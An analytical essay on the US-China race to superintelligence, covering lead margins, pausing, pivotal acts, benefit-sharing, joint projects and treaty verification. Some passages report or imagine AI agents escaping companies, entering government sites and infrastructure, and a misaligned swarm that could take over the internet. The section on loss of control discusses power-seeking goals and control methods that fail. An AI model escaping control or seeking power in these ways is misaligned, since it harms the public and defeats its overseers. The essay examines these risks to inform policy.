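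Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He thought that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, but that a two-year lead might leave enough. The country could use part of the longer lead for safety work during an intelligence explosion. China would also see that it was going to lose, and so would have a reason to accept a deal. The precipice model supports his point about the value of a margin, because in it a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

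### What a bid does to the lead

Suppose a careful leader could build a superintelligence in 12 months and its careless rival in 16. The leader then has four months to spend on safety. But if its bid frightens the rival into finishing in 13 months, the leader has only one. The table lists other possibilities.

| What happens | Leader could finish in | Rival finishes in | Time left for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
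| The rival ignores the bid | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| The rival speeds up | 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |
| Both speed up by three months | 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| The rival steals the leader's work | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| The leader cuts off the rival's chips | 12 months | 20 months | 8 months |

If the leader and its rival both speed up by three months, the leader keeps its margin, but superintelligence arrives within 13 months instead of 16. Legislators, independent researchers and anyone trying to negotiate a treaty then have three fewer months to work.

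The leader also has to guess when its rival will finish. Suppose it thinks any date between 13 and 19 months away is equally likely, so its best guess is still 16. To keep the risk of losing to 10 per cent, it has to finish within 13.6 months, so it can use only 1.6 months of its four-month lead.

A bid that shortens the lead could still be worthwhile if it made a careful winner more likely. Suppose the careless developer's system would have a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careful developer's 10 per cent. If the careful developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk is 22 per cent. A bid that raises this chance to 80 per cent, without reducing the time for safety work, lowers the overall risk to 16 per cent. But if the bid also provokes the rival, and the lost months of safety work raise the risk from the careful developer's system to 25 per cent, the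 overall risk rises to 28 per cent. With these invented numbers, the bid reduces the overall risk only if the careful developer can keep its own system's risk below 17.5 per cent.

### Leading and slowing down together

Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to be the careful leader. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he proposed that the coalition secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting chips and the equipment to make them. It would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries might decide they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei (2025) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world".

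By September 2026, Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down as well. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

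Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. Models could barely deceive people then, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can teach researchers much more, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would use the time to improve alignment and testing, and to learn what happens inside their models. If he is right, a month of safety research is worth more near the goal than years earlier, but a leader would then have to slow down just when it was most tempted to finish.

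Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of that lead.

Some analysts think the United States has a large enough lead to slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. The leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally capable. By the same relationship, if the American company gave half its computing power to safety work, it would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. It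 could therefore slow down without falling behind, provided that China didn't pool its computing power or get many more chips.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives another reason for optimism. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies held their best models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. But this wouldn't give anyone more time to prepare for a dangerous system unless the American companies also slowed their research while they held the models back.

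The danger in both analyses is theft. Parrack warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if another country can steal it overnight, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. A leader might therefore have to use part of its lead to improve security before it could rely on the rest.

### How a careful leader looks to its rival

The coalition would try to widen its lead both by working faster and by slowing its rival. Anthropic said in a 2026 paper that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their existing advantage in computing power. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal published by LawAI, the United States and its allies would use their lead to set rules, including limits on their own developers.

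In the table's last row, cutting off the rival's chips doubles the time for safety, assuming the rival doesn't respond. But NDTV reports that China has avoided buying some of the American chips it could get, to develop its own industry, and that it could restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Chip controls may add several months for safety now but create a more independent competitor later.

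Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China believe it had to act soon or accept permanent inferiority. He also points out that Amodei warns of systems escaping human control, yet assumes that whichever country builds them will be able to use them to dominate others.

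China's state press reacted similarly to the September essay, even though Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily* as saying that one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance". The newspaper compared the proposed coordination between American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say this, and its reaction doesn't show that China sped up. But it suggests that promising to be careful won't reassure a rival if the same plan calls for keeping that rival behind.

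Amodei accepts part of this criticism as it applies to companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy its safety practices. He says this works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He adds that Anthropic could set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would still work to some extent. The wish to set an example therefore justifies having a strong company, but not necessarily the strongest one.

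### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic has begun to give up some of its lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the company's six-week training delay was meant to improve the next model's security and alignment. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters comparison of this wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. The difference between the two periods is a fair measure of how much harder it is to slow down alone.

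People and older models can continue research during a waiting period. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait delays progress by only 30 days. If it would make research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. Three such waits would delay progress by about eight months, roughly as long as China's estimated lag. So waiting delays a leader most when AI systems are doing most of the research, which is also when people most need time to check what the systems are doing.

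### What happens when the margin runs out

In the original example, the leader finishes a safe system after 16 months, just before its rival finishes a dangerous one. The leader's four months of safety work have not made the rival's system any safer. To protect everyone, the leader has to persuade the rival to stop, defend the world against the rival's system, or prevent the rival from finishing it.

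Eliezer Yudkowsky's most drastic answer is a *pivotal act*, a single use of AI that changes the world's long-term prospects, in this case by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. His best-known illustration, from 2022, is an AI system that destroys all the world's graphics processors. He used it to suggest how powerful an AI would have to be to carry out a pivotal act, and didn't propose doing it.

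A pivotal act would turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. The developer could then spend decades on its next system, because nobody else would be able to build one. The developer would also have much of the power that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, even if it used its system once and then switched it off.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that merely intending to perform a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to shut down its competitors by force gives them good reason to distrust it, share less with it and try to finish first. Its employees may also distrust each other, since some will have doubts about carrying out the plan. Critch preferred to seek the same result through many people and institutions. For example, a company could use its AI system to demonstrate the danger and let governments decide what to shut down.

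Critch's alternative would probably alarm other developers much less, but it may be too slow if the leader has only four months. A company could also keep its plan secret, but competitors who understand the logic of pivotal acts might suspect one anyway. Defenders of racing therefore have a timing problem, because the leader needs to win its rivals' trust long before it is close to finishing, and a plan to overpower them is unlikely to earn that trust.

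### Winning with a system nobody can control

Yudkowsky doubted that a system weak enough to be obviously safe could perform a pivotal act. *The Manhattan Trap* finds a similar problem with any bid for a decisive military advantage. The winning system would have to be stronger than existing armed forces, every other advanced AI system and any plausible coalition of the two, so nobody could stop it if its developer lost control.

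The paper argues that a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. If progress is gradual, other countries can see the leader pulling away and have time to copy its methods or interfere. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires very rapid progress, perhaps from AI systems automating AI research. A method that controls one system may not work on another that is hundreds of times as capable, and researchers would have little time to invent a new one. They would have to specify the right goals, and training might still produce a system with different ones. Even a harmless-looking goal could lead the system to seek power, because power is useful for achieving almost anything.

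A four-month lead may be least useful for testing when progress is fast enough to make the lead decisive. If capability doubles every four months, a leader that pauses for a month to test its system can expect the results to remain roughly valid for some time after it resumes. If capability doubles every month, the system will be eight times as capable three months after the pause ends, and the results may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

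In a 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark's main objection to Amodei's coalition plan was loss of control. He argued that the plan assumes someone will learn how to control the AI before the race ends. If nobody does, the democracies cannot win, and it makes no difference which country loses control first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed. A leader that has hurried for 12 months could reach its four-month pause with few safety researchers and little understanding of its own system.

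These objections are strongest if control is very difficult. In the second part of his essay, Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how the company would find out it was wrong. The defence of racing is fairly strong if the remaining problems would take four months to solve, but if they would take ten years, no developer has had a long enough lead.

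### Who would control the winner?

A developer that kept control would have enormous power at home. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a system that could defeat foreign armies could also help the people in charge of it overthrow their own government. Those people might be the heads of a company, the leader of a national project or a few security officials. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the American constitution, but its checks work only if no one can overpower everyone else.

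The paper argues that a superintelligence, like a soldier who can refuse an illegal order, would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles requires law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and a fast, secret project leaves the public no time to take part. The paper therefore doubts that a race could preserve democracy, even if a democratic country won it.

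It describes war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to winning. If a country had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51 per cent. A long lead might improve its chances with the last two by giving engineers time to test the system and legislators time to set rules for it, but a lead that alarmed rivals would make war more likely.

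The company in front may be a poor choice to set those rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Common rules might protect both the public and Anthropic's position, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much each aim had influenced the rules.

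### Would merging the projects help?

A country with several competing companies could combine them into one national project, so that they no longer had to fear each other and the country could use its whole lead over foreign rivals. By Parrack's figures, if the United States and China each pooled all their computing power, the American project would have nine times as much as the Chinese one, while the leading American company has only 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If research speed kept the same relationship to computing power, the American project would be about three times as fast as the Chinese one, instead of 1.9 times. It could do two-thirds of its work more slowly and carefully and still have a comfortable margin.

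Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought considered in 2024 whether the West should have only one AGI project. They found that merging projects would reduce racing between Western companies but might intensify the race with China. A government project might protect its secrets better, but it would be a more important target for spies. They worried most about concentrated power, since one group would control the most capable systems and no other Western developer could check its power. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a bad idea.

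A merger also looks more like a bid for a singleton than several companies selling chatbots do. China might respond by merging its own companies, which would remove some of the American advantage. If the national project made a serious mistake, the United States would have no comparable project to notice it or offer an alternative.

Companies could get some of the benefit without merging, by agreeing on safety standards and a maximum pace. Amodei proposes this as the second step of his plan, and says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Companies could still criticise each other, and none would gain by skipping tests that all of them had to do. China might still see the agreement as a bid by the whole group, as *China Daily* did, but it would give nobody sole control of a superintelligence.

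### When the defence works

The defence of racing works only if several conditions hold at once:

- The lead is longer than the remaining safety work, even on a pessimistic guess about the rival's progress.
- The bid gains the leader at least as many months as it gains the rival.
- Other countries can't steal the lead or end it by attacking.
- The leader can deal with a dangerous rival system when the margin runs out.
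- People outside the project can stop its leaders from misusing the winning system.
- The leader really does slow down.

A single American company in 2026 fails the first test because its closest competitors are at most a few months behind. The American companies together come closer to passing, with a lead over China of perhaps seven months, but only if they slow down together and protect their work. For them, the argument supports using that lead carefully much more than it supports sprinting to lengthen it, since a sprint could lose more months than it gained.

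Whether the leader would slow down may be the hardest thing to know in advance. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, so today's reluctance may not last. But Anthropic has already dropped a promise to pause, and American officials did not slow the Manhattan Project when they learned that Germany had no bomb. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will see every month spent on safety as a month of its lead lost. A law that specified in advance when the leader must slow down, and gave independent inspectors the power to enforce it, would be more reliable than the leader's intentions.

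## Can the prize be shared or the race called off?

A law that slowed the leader would still leave it with the whole prize, so its rivals would still fear coming second. Several proposals are meant to reduce that fear without anyone trying to build a singleton. Companies could promise in advance to share what they win, states could combine their work in a joint project, or everyone could agree not to build superintelligence yet.

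### Paying the losers

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the output of the world economy. For example, a company might owe nothing on profits up to 1 per cent of world output and half of everything above that. If world output were $120 trillion and the company made $6 trillion in profit, it would pay $2.4 trillion, or almost $300 for every person alive.

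The promise costs a company very little when it signs, because it is nowhere near earning that much. Later, breaking the promise would save it trillions of dollars. Courts could enforce the promise against an ordinary company, but not against one too powerful for any government to overrule. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. But the losers need the assurance before anyone has built the system, and they would have to trust that the winner had not tampered with it.

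OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns was a similar promise, since its nonprofit was to keep everything above the limit. In October 2025, long before the limit had cost investors anything, the company restructured and the nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares instead. The nonprofit will probably do better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if OpenAI wins almost everything, the outcome rivals fear most.

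A promise to share might help a great deal if it could be made credible. In the pause-or-race model of Roussel and colleagues, states find it easier to pause when losing safely is less bad. The table uses the paper's payoffs for two evenly matched states that have a fairly good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. As before, a safe win is worth 1.

| What a safe loser gets, compared with the winner | Cost above which they can pause if they trust each other | Cost above which they pause even without trust |
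|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Suppose a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner takes everything, the two states will pause only if they trust each other, but if the loser gets half as much as the winner, they will pause even without that trust.

But the loser's payoff in this model depends not just on money but also on how hostile the two sides are and how quickly the winner could turn its system into military power. A company might accept a share of the winner's profits, but a government is unlikely to see that as compensation for having its nuclear deterrent neutralized.

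### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but the charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If a company kept this promise, the leader would have one fewer competitor to fear and would gain many skilled people. In the precipice model, the company would be acting as though its enmity towards the leader were close to zero.

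OpenAI has never announced that it is acting on its charter's promise to help a rival. The charter isn't a contract with its competitors, so they couldn't sue to enforce the promise, and the 2025 restructuring did not make it a legal duty. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close enough to AGI.

Anthropic, with its emphasis on safety, is the obvious candidate, but the two companies' best models were almost level in June 2026. If OpenAI's executives thought Anthropic had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, they could easily think the same of their own company. They could then say that Anthropic would not build it *before* OpenAI, so the promise did not apply.

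A serious flaw in the promise is that it is easiest to apply when one company is far ahead, but in the precipice model the danger is greatest when the competitors are close. A company that has fallen far behind also has less help to offer.

There are also commercial and legal obstacles. OpenAI's investors did not buy shares so that the company could work for Anthropic, and competition authorities would scrutinize an agreement between two of the largest AI developers to stop competing. The companies came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when the OpenAI board that had just dismissed Sam Altman approached Anthropic about a merger. Dario Amodei turned it down. The approach arose from a crisis over who should run OpenAI and had little to do with Anthropic being close to AGI.

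### One project for everyone

States would need a share of the control as well as the money. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits and ban everyone else from doing the same work. Companies could still build narrow AI systems for particular tasks.

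MAGIC would be close to an agreed singleton, though only for one technology, much like the atomic energy authority the United States proposed in 1946. With no competitors, its researchers could spend ten extra years on safety if they needed to. The proposal deliberately leaves out the hardest parts, which are whether states would agree to the ban and which rules would enforce it.

Bargaining over control of a joint project could itself become a race. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash analysed how two rational parties would divide the gains from a deal. In the simplest case, each gets what it would have had without the deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Suppose a joint project is worth 100, and without it the leading state expects 40 from a race and the other state expects 10. The deal adds 50, so the leading state gets 65 and the other gets 35.

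Now suppose that the laggard speeds up before signing, so that both sides would expect the leader to get 30 from a race and the laggard 20. The deal still adds 50, but the split is now 55 to 45. The laggard has gained 10 by racing, even though both sides always expected to sign. The leader has a similar reason to extend its lead. Both sides might take real risks with unfinished systems just to get more votes on the board.

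Something like this happened when the main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets. The American plan based the limits on the ships each country already had. Japan had commissioned a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, less than three weeks before the conference opened. The Americans said it wasn't finished and wanted it scrapped. Japan insisted on keeping it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. Even so, the treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, so some jockeying at the start doesn't have to ruin an agreement. The parties to a joint AI project could reduce such jockeying by basing each member's share on its strength at a past date.

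Members could also keep competing inside the project. They would have to agree on whose values the system should follow and who could give it orders. Any of them might try to place loyal people in key jobs, or leave and start a rival project using what its scientists had learned. States left out of the consortium might see it as a bid by its members for a singleton.

No such project exists, and US President Donald Trump has rejected a much smaller step. In September 2026 he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI, and perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most estimates put the lead at six to nine months, and a leader who overestimates his lead will ask for more control than his rival is willing to give.

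### Agreeing not to build it

The simplest way to call off the race would be for everyone to stop. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

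The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but it has less force against a prohibition that also covers Alibaba, if it can be enforced in China.

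A mutual prohibition would freeze the competitors in their present positions, which would suit the leader best. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence was safe, or governments might disagree about whether scientists had agreed. If both countries kept building data centres during the prohibition, they could begin a much faster race as soon as it ended.

An earlier appeal did not stop the leading companies. In March 2023 the same institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI in the same month.

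Some later proposals ask for less than a prohibition. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is about controlling the speed of development, and in it computer scientists ask for work on the tools an international slowdown would need. That request is modest, but it may be a better place to start than a prohibition, since nobody can yet check whether a rival has slowed down.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even less demanding. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies police themselves under the accord, each with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might stop a company from quietly cutting its safety tests, which would make competition between the six less dangerous. But the accord does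 not limit how fast they develop AI, and no Chinese company signed it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The White House's name for it, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention only exchanging views on risks and benefits, and don't commit either side to any limits.

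An incident channel could still prevent a war. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents escaping from a company in one country and getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other, much as OpenAI's agents entered government websites. The second country might think the intrusion was a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could reassure it, if it believed the explanation. The investor Stephen Wu says in the same article that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

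Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race will encourage countries, especially weaker ones that are losing ground, to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent. The agreement would make this path to war less likely if both sides kept to it.

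It is hard to know how much the agreement matters. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The agreement also does not limit the race itself. Bessent said that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the leaders met, the US government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips.

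Trump went further than Bessent on 20 November, telling reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when they would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if he wants the two leaders to set rules between themselves, but he may also have no particular rules in mind.

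The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it produced anything. Expectations were low. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, though in September Trump had given that lead as his reason for not sharing or slowing down.

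So by late November 2026 the two countries had a channel for emergencies, a spoken understanding about weapons and a promise of future rules. These may make the competition less likely to end in war, but they don't give either side reason to believe the other will stop short of superintelligence.

### What inspectors would have to check

A treaty would have to limit what a developer needs to build superintelligence, because inspectors who looked for the superintelligence itself would find it too late.

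Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which come from only a few factories. Each chip could be entered in an international register when it left the factory, and inspectors could visit a random sample to see where the chips were and how they were being used. If a country was misusing 1 per cent of its registered chips, a check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. But inspectors would not find chips that were never registered. As Trump said of the Chinese in November, "they'll make them themselves" if America doesn't sell them chips, so factories inside China would have to take part too.

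Satellites can often find a large data centre, partly by the heat it gives off, but they can't show whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or run a video service. Its users may also be different from its owner. The American restrictions announced on 16 November, for example, cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. Enforcing a treaty would therefore require knowing who was using each data centre.

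In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check what chips have been used to train. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, including its data and settings. The inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the saved snapshots. A developer that had trained something else would have to invent a false record that matched the snapshots.

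Such a record contains some of a company's most valuable secrets, and inspections that reveal secrets are difficult to negotiate, as the Americans and Soviets found with the Baruch Plan. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. That might eventually allow inspections that reveal less, but it can't help enforce a treaty to delay AGI, because the treaty would have to take effect before AGI exists.

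The limits would also have to become stricter over time. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halves every year as methods improve, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 12,500 in three years. A treaty that could safely exempt small data centres when it was signed might have to cover thousands of them later.

### Why a hidden project matters so much

No inspection system will find everything. How much this matters depends on what a cheat could win.

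Suppose a state that cheats successfully gains 4, and one that is caught loses 4. Cheating is not worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If the prize is a singleton and successful cheating gains 96, with the loss still at 4, inspectors need at least a 96 per cent chance. A harsher penalty would help, but nobody could impose one on a state that had already won.

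Hidden projects are also more frightening to the states that keep their word. A country that breaks a limit on missiles gets some extra missiles, and the others can build more once they find out. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner control over everyone else, the other states may find out too late to respond. And because they have stopped competing, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's former computing power could still finish first if it stayed hidden long enough.

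A state that thinks this way might start a secret project as insurance. If its rival discovered the project, the treaty could collapse and the race could resume faster than before, because each side would now have proof that the other cheats.

A smaller prize would make cheating easier to deter. If states could rely on a share of the benefits without cheating, so that a successful cheat gained only 48 more than an honest state, inspectors could miss almost twice as many cheats and still keep cheating from being worthwhile. They would need to catch about 92 per cent instead of 96. Sharing control as well could further reduce the gain from cheating, and with it the number of secrets each side had to show the other.
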